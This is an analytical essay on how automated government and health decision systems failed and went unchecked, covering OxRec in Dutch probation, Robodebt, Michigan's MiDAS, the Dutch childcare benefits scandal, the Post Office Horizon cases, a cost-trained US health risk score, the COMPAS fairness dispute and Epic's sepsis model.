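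Individual officers had little chance of spotting the problem. They saw the final percentage but not the weights, so they could not tell which answers had pushed a score up. Many officers never learn whether the people they assess reoffend. The service's three tools for male sex offenders are easier to follow, because each answer earns a whole number of points that the officer can see and add up. The Inspectorate found no calculation errors in those tools.

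The service received one public warning. In 2020 Professor Gijs van Dijck argued in a Dutch law journal that OxRec's neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because some neighbourhoods have many residents with a migration background and the score would therefore act as a proxy for ethnicity. The probation service answered that the Dutch version does not ask about ethnicity, and the minister that the score reflects socio-economic status. Neither reply addressed his point that a variable can stand in for ethnicity without naming it. The service also said that the neighbourhood score changed the result by only 0 to 2% on average, which, if true, left little reason to keep it.

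The Inspectorate found that in the following five years the probation service took no steps to prevent, measure or reduce possible discrimination. Its director, Jessica Westerik, told Dutch television that the service had taken the warning "very seriously" but that there was enough scientific evidence at the time to treat neighbourhood and income as relevant, DutchNews.nl reported. A study of discrimination would have given someone a reason to examine the scores closely, though it might have missed the swapped formulas, which Van Dijck's warning did not cover.

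### Could the probation officers have caught it?

In principle, the officers were an internal check, because they saw every score before it reached a court and could depart from it if they gave reasons. The tool's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, states that there is "always meaningful human intervention".

The training made that harder. An internal podcast told officers not to push OxRec aside and said their own judgement was about as reliable as a coin toss. It recommended using both, but an officer who believed that comparison would have had little reason to overrule OxRec. For cases where OxRec gave a rating of "low" and the officer thought "medium", the podcast suggested checking whether the percentage was one or two points short of the next category and adjusting their judgement accordingly. In the simulation, the average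 error for general reoffending was more than twice that.

The order in which officers worked may also have mattered. They filled in OxRec last, saw the result and then had to enter their final judgement straight away. The Inspectorate saw a risk of automation bias and of anchoring, in which the first number a person sees pulls their own estimate towards it. The five officers it interviewed said that OxRec counted as much as their own assessment, left them with less to think through and justify, and could decide doubtful cases. Some also said that they still had to give full reasons and could depart from the score. Five interviews are not many, but an earlier analysis by Chantal van den Berg and colleagues at VU Amsterdam points the same way. They found that the OxRec score and the person's criminal record had the most influence on the officer's final judgement, though they did not consider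 the score decisive. For violent reoffending, the score was the strongest factor.

Officers' final judgements matched OxRec's category in 78% of cases, which is not enough on its own to establish that they deferred to the tool. If an officer and the software each put 50% of people in the low category, 30% in medium and 20% in high at random, they would still agree 38% of the time (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04). Both also use many of the same facts, such as past convictions and drug use, so an officer who never saw the score might agree with it far more often than that. Officers overruled the tool in the other 22% of cases, but this rate doesn't establish whether they did so when it was wrong.

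Recording each officer's judgement before revealing the score would show how often officers change their minds after seeing it. For past cases, the swapped formulas created something close to an experiment. If the service still has the answers officers entered, it could recalculate the scores and find the cases where the software defects changed the category. Officers who judged independently should have agreed with the software noticeably less often in those cases than in similar ones where the category was right.

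In Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), a letter to parliament, state secretary A.C.L. Rutte wrote that nobody can establish afterwards whether the defects led to different advice, because a human judgement cannot be reconstructed. That is probably true of any one case, but it is much less convincing for tens of thousands of cases taken together, because comparing the advice across them does not require knowing what a particular officer was thinking.

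His successor, Van Bruggen, answered no in *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026) when asked whether there were known cases of people who had demonstrably received an unjustly heavier punishment because of algorithmic estimates. That answer shows little if nobody has looked for such cases. Westerik said she could not rule out that people had left prison too early or received longer sentences, but thought the likelihood "very low".

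### The suspension

The Inspectorate told the probation service's board about its first findings in July 2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the findings became public. In *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), a member of parliament asked why it had not stopped sooner, and Van Bruggen replied that the change affected many employees and that new working arrangements took time to prepare. Preparation may explain some of the delay, but seven months is a long time to keep sending courts a score that the service had reason to distrust. A note in each report could have warned judges in the meantime.

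During the pause, officers assess the risk of reoffending without OxRec, and colleagues review their work, with a second officer reading the advice, for example. The service intends to bring the tool back once it has made all the improvements. By mid-February 2026 the Algorithm Register listed OxRec as "in development", with a new Dutch validation under way. The service is also investigating whether the neighbourhood and income variables discriminate. Van Bruggen said it would remove them only if the distinction they make is unjustified, and he promised parliament a progress report in autumn 2026.

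The service has also promised to verify the whole program before anyone uses it again. Correcting one defect at a time would be risky, because the swap had been hiding the effect of the six-month rule. Rutte confirmed in his letter that the service had repaired the swap, but did not say whether it had also changed the rule. If it had not, the repair caused the program to apply the wrong formula to people with short prison terms for the first time.

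## Benefit systems that treated their own output as proof

Some of OxRec's errors arose because the software did not follow its specification, but a benefit system can demand money from people who owe nothing even when it works exactly as specified. This happens when an automated suspicion is treated as a finding unless the accused person disproves it, which lawyers call a reversed burden of proof.

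The suspicion usually comes from data matching, in which an agency compares what claimants reported with records from employers or the tax office. A mismatch is a good reason to ask questions. The claimant may have hidden some income, but the employer may also have entered the wrong dates, or the two records may cover different periods. Under a normal burden of proof, the agency has to find out which explanation is right before it demands repayment. If the burden is reversed, the agency writes to the claimant and treats the mismatch as a debt unless it gets a convincing answer, even if the letter went to an old address.

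A check for this failure has to test whether the agency has enough evidence for its conclusion. Recalculating the debt will not expose the problem, because the arithmetic can be correct even when the evidence is insufficient.

### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. A person's entitlement depended on their income in each fortnight, so recipients reported their earnings every fortnight. The scheme compared those reports with annual income from the tax office. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, describes the process:

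1. The system took the person's employment income for the whole year from tax office data.
2. It spread that income evenly over the fortnights in the year.
3. It compared this average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits, and treated any excess as undeclared income.
4. The department invited the person to provide evidence against this inference.
5. If the person failed to disprove it, the department demanded repayment.

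Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, at A$2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job and receives benefits from January to June, correctly reporting no earnings in each of those 13 fortnights. The system divides A$26,000 by 26 and assigns her A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year. It therefore treats A$13,000 as undeclared income from the months when she received benefits. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar she earned above A$100 a fortnight (an invented rule, simpler than the real ones), the system would calculate a debt of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total, although she owes nothing.

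The average is also A$1,000 too low for each fortnight that she worked, but this doesn't help her, because she wasn't claiming benefits then. Anyone whose pay varies earns less than their average in some fortnights, which is when they are most likely to need benefits. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, whose author wrote an expert report on averaging, points out that students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

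Averaging gives the right answer for someone with the same pay every fortnight. Before Robodebt, officials had used it occasionally, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that their pay was regular. This history comes from a government summary of the later public inquiry, which the foreign affairs department (DFAT) released under freedom of information law. Robodebt applied averaging on a far larger scale and without that evidence.

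The department had reason to expect errors. According to the summary, its own 2014 analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff calculated by hand. An average was therefore very poor evidence of what a particular person owed. The figure doesn't mean that 95% of people owed nothing, since some of the differences may have been small and some of the true debts may have been larger.

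The scheme also depended on people responding. In a 2015 pilot with 2,600 recipients, about 60% did not respond when the department tried to contact them, far more than it had assumed. Those who did respond could struggle to find evidence, because the scheme covered income from as far back as 2010–11 and few people keep payslips from a casual job for five years.

The department later defended the scheme with a figure that relied on the same assumption. It announced that about 80% of the initial letters it sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the other 20% an error rate. Neither number measures accuracy, because if a recipient never replied, the department could raise a debt from the tax data that had prompted the letter, and that letter then counted among the 80%.

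### Ignored legal advice

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, examined how the scheme had lasted so long. The Department of Human Services designed and ran Robodebt, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy and had lawyers who knew the legislation.

Before the scheme started, those lawyers advised that a debt based on averaged annual income "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". According to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, Social Services received this advice in November 2014, but there is no evidence that it passed the advice on to Human Services at the time. In January 2015, Social Services raised its legal objections with Human Services. According to the DFAT summary, a Human Services manager, Mark Withnell, then removed the references to averaging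 and to the need for new legislation from a draft brief to the minister. The proposal that reached a Cabinet committee in March 2015 said there would be "no change to how income is assessed", and the committee approved it.

The Royal Commission concluded that Withnell had deliberately misled Cabinet, and that Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. The National Anti-Corruption Commission examined six people referred by the Royal Commission. It found that Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officers in 2015, and that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had done so by intentionally misleading the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. The Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer either of them for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence. It cleared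 the other four of corrupt conduct, including Campbell and Scott Morrison, the minister in 2015 and later prime minister. The two inquiries applied different tests, so clearing Campbell of corruption does not mean that she managed the scheme properly.

Some staff noticed the problem without any legal advice. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who had no power to stop the letters, told her superiors in early 2016 that the process could not collect the information needed to investigate a discrepancy properly. A year later she wrote to Campbell. The Royal Commission found that Campbell did not engage with her concerns.

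After heavy public criticism, the department added a manual step in 2017 before it could calculate a debt by averaging. The debts were still unlawful because staff could base them on an average alone. Most of the harm may have come after this change. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 after the changes, or about 81% of the total. Not every review ended in a debt, but the figures show that the manual step did little to restrain the scheme.

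### Refunds and compensation

About 433,000 people received illegitimate debts totalling an estimated A$1.73 billion, according to *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for a royal commission. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. Some people went without food, and several died by suicide after the department raised debts against them.

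In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaged tax data was unlawful, and announced that it would stop relying on averages alone. In 2020 it promised to refund what people had paid on such debts and to cancel the rest. A class action settlement added A$112 million in compensation. Money magazine calculated in *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* that 54% of recipients received less than A$300 and a quarter less than A$50.

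The Royal Commission's evidence led to a second settlement. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reported that a Federal Court judge approved a further A$548.5 million in June 2026. About 125,000 registered claimants share A$475 million of that, an average of A$3,800 each. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* described a government plan to exempt the money from tax and from benefit income tests, and the bill passed in September 2026, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). Without the exemption, compensation for a false debt might have reduced someone's benefits. The company that funded the lawsuit has gone to an appeals court over its own share, according to Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026).

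SBS News puts Robodebt's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The package of measures that included it was supposed to save A$1.5 billion over five years.

### MiDAS and automatic findings of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency used software to decide that people had committed fraud, a more serious accusation than owing money. Fraud normally requires intent to deceive, and a mismatch between two sets of records is not direct evidence of intent.

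The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, began operating in October 2013 and compared benefit claims with employers' records. A federal appeals court summarised the claimants' allegations in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). When the software found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. If the claimant did not reply within ten days, the software issued a finding of fraud with no staff involved. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, plus interest, and the agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

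MiDAS spread income evenly over time, as Robodebt did. Suppose a man earns US$1,300 a week for the first six weeks of a quarter, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other seven. Dividing his US$7,800 by 13 gives US$600 a week, so he seems to have worked through every week of his claim. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records, obtained by the Detroit Free Press, showing that the US$47 million system also had a fault in importing data, which often led it to accuse people without having all the information it needed.

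Between October 2013 and August 2015, MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state later reviewed some of them and found that 93% of those were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the counts behind that percentage. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) confirms that in 2016 the agency reviewed more than 20,000 cases decided by computer, and gives interim results for another group in which staff had some part.

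| How the agency made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Findings overturned | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| With some staff involvement | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |

The 93% figure applies only to MiDAS's findings of fraud. Some people wrongly accused of fraud may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake. The error rate was much lower when staff were involved, but we can't tell from this how many errors they caught, since they may have handled different kinds of cases. Nearly half of their findings were still wrong. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had originally averaged wage information, so staff had often accepted the same weak evidence as the software.

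The agency said it stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, but John Philo of the Sugar Law Center, a legal organisation, said the state was still deciding fraud cases automatically the following May (Michigan Public, 2016).

Accused claimants sued in 2015, and the state first argued that they had waited too long. InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* reports that a state lawyer disclosed at one hearing that MiDAS had also searched for fraud in claims from the six years before its launch. The claimants' lawyer, Jennifer Lord, worried that some of the people accused over those older claims would have no remedy. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the time limit for suing started when the state took a person's money, and in 2022 it held that people could seek damages for due process violations. The state settled for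 US$20 million later that year. It had already agreed to sweeping reforms in 2017, according to Bridge Michigan.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of misusing childcare benefits, mostly during the 2010s. An algorithm caused only part of the harm, although many accounts blame it.

From 2013 the authority used a risk model that scored benefit applications and sent those with the highest scores to officials to examine. The model did not decide that anyone owed money. For some of that time, one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and in 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this unlawful and discriminatory.

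Officials also chose targets without the model. In 2014 they stopped payments to about 300 families because they suspected the families' childminding agency, without first establishing that each family had done something wrong. Parents then had to send in proof, and officials often failed to tell them which documents were missing.

The size of the debts came from the law and how the authority and the courts read it. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves. Suppose a family received €10,000 in benefits and had to contribute €1,000, but could prove it had paid only €900. Under the authority's all-or-nothing reading, the family had to repay the full €10,000, whereas a proportionate rule would have reduced the benefit slightly. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the authority's reading until October 2019.

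Removing nationality from the model would have made the selection fairer, but any family it selected would still have faced the same demand for proof and the same huge debt. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" and blamed the tax authority, the government, parliament and the courts. The government resigned a month later.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

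Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software, sometimes recorded shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office prosecuted the subpostmasters who ran its branches for the missing money. Courts decided guilt, but a rule of evidence made Horizon's records very hard to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before relying on its records. Since then, as the Law Gazette explains, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence otherwise. Subpostmasters could rarely find such evidence because the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the technical records. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on the basis of Horizon data. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) acknowledged the weakness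 of the presumption and asked for views on changing it. The legal charity JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) briefing supported an amendment that would set conditions for admitting computer evidence. The presumption still applied in March 2026, when Lord Beamish called it an "absurdity" in the House of Lords, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Lord Stockwood, a minister, has said that work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", as reported in GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*.

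### Why appeals caught the errors so late

Michigan's state auditor found that in 2014 the unemployment agency had failed to give accused claimants proper notice, so they could not appeal before the deadline, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The governor's office then said that state law prevented it from reviewing cases more than a year old. Sander Levin, a member of Congress, replied that the US Department of Labor had told his office this was untrue in cases where the state agency had broken federal rules.

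In Australia, people appealed, and some won early. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the minister Bill Shorten told parliament that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, had questioned the legal basis for averaging in a series of rulings from 2016. On 8 March 2017 the tribunal ruled that averaging was unlawful because an average was not enough evidence of a debt. Human Services did not challenge the ruling, but it kept using averages for everyone else. The department gave up only one debt when it lost an appeal, but challenging the ruling in a higher court risked a public judgment against the whole scheme.

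Few people outside the case could learn from the ruling, because the tribunal did not routinely publish its first-level decisions on benefits. Elizabeth Bundy, the department's official in charge of appeals, never read it, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). A year later the department's chief lawyer, Annette Musolino, told Renée Leon, the new head of Human Services, about another critical decision. Leon requested a copy and asked, "Did we make an error?" Musolino replied that the department had not. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later concluded that the scheme's use of averaging was inaccurate and unlawful.

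The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, could have considered the scheme as a whole. His office asked Social Services about the scheme's legality in early 2017. The department withheld the 2014 advice, then sent it and falsely explained that Human Services had changed the scheme to address the concerns. The head of Social Services also signed a letter stating that the scheme met legal requirements, without checking whether his department had advice to the contrary. The Ombudsman gave the letter substantial weight and reported in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. Both departments then cited his report as evidence that the scheme was lawful, although he had based his conclusion largely on their assurances.

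A court could have settled the matter, but an agency can sometimes avoid a judgment by dropping the debt. Victoria Legal Aid brought a case for Madeleine Masterton in February 2019, and the department then recalculated her debt as zero. The government conceded a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, in November 2019, more than two and a half years after the tribunal's ruling.

The Royal Commission recommended that the government publish first-level benefit rulings and track those with wider implications. That would help, but agencies should also count how often they lose appeals. In Michigan, the state auditor found that only 8% of appeals had upheld the fraud finding. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so this figure alone does not prove that most findings were wrong, but it is a good reason to examine a random sample of the cases that nobody appealed. If the error rate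 was already close to 93% in the first few months, a sample of 100 findings drawn then would have included about 93 wrong ones.

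## Risk scores that predict the wrong thing

Risk scores can be harder to audit than fraud findings, because the records an auditor would use may measure the wrong thing in the same way as the score. An auditor who re-examines 100 fraud findings has a clear standard, since each person either committed fraud or did not.

Developers often cannot measure what an organisation cares about, so they predict a proxy. A hospital might use the cost of people's care as a proxy for how ill they are, and a court might use arrest records as a proxy for who will commit a crime. A proxy error occurs when a system predicts the proxy well but is wrong about what the proxy stands for. Researchers call this label bias when the mismatch is worse for some groups than others, because the "label" is what a model learns to predict.

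Suppose two women have equally severe diabetes. One lives near a clinic, sees a specialist regularly and costs her insurer $9,000 a year. The other cannot get time off work for appointments and costs $5,000. A model that predicts both bills to the dollar will rank the first woman as needier. Recalculating the scores by hand would reveal no mistake. Comparing predictions with outcomes could have exposed OxRec's swapped formulas, but here the predictions would match the following year's bills exactly. An auditor would need a measure of health that does not depend on spending, such as a blood sugar test, to see that the women are equally ill.

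### A health score trained on cost

US health systems run care management programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and more primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose whom to enrol. By industry estimates, they use these tools on about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the outcome it was predicting, which outsiders rarely get to see.

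The study covered primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia than White patients with the same score, so the gap was not just due to how doctors recorded diagnoses.

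The algorithm did not use race. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs, and it did so about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes care harder to get, even for people with insurance, and that distrust of doctors or discrimination by them may further reduce spending. A model that predicted costs accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

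To estimate how many places Black patients had lost because of this, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real score could achieve that, because the simulation used illnesses that the hospital recorded after the algorithm had made its predictions. The researchers' second experiment, in which they trained three new models on the hospital's data to predict different outcomes, is a better guide to what a developer could do.

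| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to an insurer. But care management saves money mainly by preventing emergencies, so even an insurer that cared only about its budget had reason to predict avoidable cost instead of total cost. That change alone would have raised the share of Black patients by about half.

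Doctors decided on most enrolments and could see patient details that the score left out, but they did little to correct its errors. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.83). Picking the patients with the most predicted illness at each score level would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

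The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. Doctors can only diagnose people they see, so a patient who avoids clinics may have few recorded illnesses as well as low bills. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) point out that a model trained on whether a doctor has ever diagnosed diabetes could underestimate risk in groups with less access to care, whereas blood tests of a whole survey sample also find undiagnosed cases.

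Proxy errors can also arise when a score predicts only some of the outcomes that matter. The Framingham Risk Score, an early tool for deciding who should take cholesterol-lowering drugs, predicted coronary heart disease but not heart failure, which is more common among Black Americans. Coots and colleagues write that later tools added strokes and other conditions, but one of the main replacements still left out heart failure. The American Heart Association's newer PREVENT equations include it.

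### What changed after the study

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then changed only the model's target, to one that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues described this as a first step towards a future version of the product.

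The paper did not name the product, but New York's regulators identified it as UnitedHealth's Impact Pro. On 25 October 2019, acting on the academics' findings, the state's financial and health regulators told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. In their letter, they called the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not", as Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* reported. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the Society of Actuaries had earlier evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one. That external check could not have revealed the problem because it judged the algorithms' accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

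Researchers have since looked for ways to detect a bad target before anyone uses the score. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, from 2025, compares how readily a model learns from each group's data. With total cost as the target, high-risk Black and White patients differed significantly on this measure. With active chronic conditions as the target, the difference disappeared. A developer could run this test before launch, but only on targets that someone has proposed and collected data on.

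### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, COMPAS uses 137 questions, such as whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail, and produces scores from 1 to 10. Scores of 1–4 count as low risk, 5–7 as medium and 8–10 as high. Equivant, which was called Northpointe when the dispute began, owns the formula.

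In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the risk scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the two years after they were scored. It treated any score above 4 as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate: share of non-reoffenders with a score above 4 | 45% | 23% |
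| False negative rate: share of reoffenders with a score of 4 or below | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value: share of people with a score above 4 who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. The tool's developer, equivant, relied on the third row. Its *Response to ProPublica* objected that ProPublica had ignored the groups' different base rates (the share of each group that reoffends) and argued that the tool was equally accurate for both. On this view, a judge can give a score above 4 about the same weight whatever the defendant's race.

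ProPublica had published much the same evidence itself. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) wrote that COMPAS correctly predicted reoffending at roughly the same rate for White defendants (59%) and Black defendants (63%). These figures are positive predictive values, though readers often mistake them for overall accuracy, which also counts the low scores that proved right. Based on the error rates in the table, overall accuracy was about 67% for White defendants and 64% for Black defendants. Only 20% of COMPAS's predictions of violent reoffending proved correct.

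### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides were measuring quantities that usually cannot be equal at the same time. The following equation holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who reoffend.
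- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool does not flag.
- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags.

The equation follows from counting people. In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 40%, and a tool has a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 35% in both.

| | Group A (p = 50%) | Group B (p = 40%) |
|---|---|---|
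| Reoffenders | 500 | 400 |
| Reoffenders flagged (65%) | 325 | 260 |
| All people flagged (previous row ÷ 0.6) | 542 | 433 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 217 | 173 |
| Non-reoffenders in the group | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups (the PPV is the same), and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet a person who does not reoffend is about one and a half times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. Group A has more reoffenders, so at the same PPV the tool produces more false alarms there, and they fall on a smaller number of non-reoffenders. To lower group A's false positive rate to 29% without changing the PPV, the tool would have to miss 57% of that group's reoffenders. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool never raises a false alarm.

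In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. Chouldechova found unequal error rates at every cutoff, not only at ProPublica's low one, which some critics had blamed for the disparity. She also found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated, so a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its data, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only among non-reoffenders and the second only among reoffenders. But it inflated the positive predictive values the developer relied on. Chouldechova used the same data, so her base rates are probably too high as well, though her argument holds as long as they differ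 between groups.

Which measure deserves more weight depends on what the court does with the score. Suppose a judge adds 12 months to the sentence of everyone with a score above 4. At ProPublica's rates, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve an average of 5.4 extra months, and White ones 2.8. If a high score led to job training instead, Black defendants would get more help at the same rates. ProPublica measured neither effect, because it compared scores with later offences, not with sentences. *Algorithmic fairness*, a 2025 article on regulation, goes too far in inferring from ProPublica's figures that more White reoffenders received lighter sentences or parole.

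Coots and colleagues argue that equalising error rates can harm every group. Their example is lung cancer screening, where a scan is worthwhile for people whose estimated risk is above 2%. With that cutoff, screening would miss 44% of Hispanic people with lung cancer and 10% of Black people with it, because the groups' risks differ. Equalising the miss rates at about 15% would require cutoffs of 1.1% for Hispanic people and 2.3% for Black people. Some Hispanic people would then have scans likely to do them more harm than good, and a Black person with a risk of 2.2% would not be offered a worthwhile scan.

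That argument is strong in medicine, where the same patient bears the harms and gets the benefits, but weaker in court, where a false positive harms the defendant and the protection goes to other people. It also depends on accurate risk estimates. Courts have data on arrests and charges, not on all crime, and if police watch one group more closely, its recorded base rate will be too high. COMPAS could then be calibrated for arrests while overstating how often members of that group commit crimes.

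ProPublica and Northpointe were both competent to check COMPAS, but they reached opposite conclusions because they applied different standards. A third expert would not have settled the disagreement unless someone had first decided which errors the courts should care about most. An internal check has the same problem. A program would reject COMPAS if it required equal error rates and approve it if it required equal predictive value.

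### COMPAS against untrained people

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested whether COMPAS predicted reoffending better than members of the public did. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes how they recruited 400 people online, showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants, and asked whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time.

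The comparison was less damaging to risk scores in general than it first appeared. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* repeated the experiment and again found that people and algorithms performed almost equally well, but algorithms did better on three other datasets. Their advantage was largest when participants weren't told after each answer whether they were right, and judges rarely get such immediate feedback either.

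Still, 65% is not impressive. With the corrected reoffending rate of 36.2%, predicting that nobody would reoffend would be right about 64% of the time. That prediction would be useless for deciding whom to release because it treats everyone alike, while COMPAS ranks people better than chance. But a court that heard only that its tool was "65% accurate" would have a poor idea of how useful the tool was.

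American courts still use COMPAS and similar tools. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that several jurisdictions have restricted or withdrawn them, and that Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS only with written warnings. The paper also finds that there is no systematic way to report or investigate the tools' errors, so a county that discovers a problem has no standard way to alert the others.

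### Epic's sepsis model

Hospitals can usually learn within days whether a prediction about a patient came true, so medical scores should be easier to check than sentencing tools. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of patient record software, released a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can damage the organs and kill, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals used the model, but many adopted it without testing it on their own patients.

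Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where random guessing would give 0.5. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that in this test, at the alert threshold, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of the stays, so the model missed about 1,700 cases and raised roughly 6,000 false alarms.

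Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital therefore could not have relied on Epic's or Michigan's figures to predict how the model would perform on its own wards.

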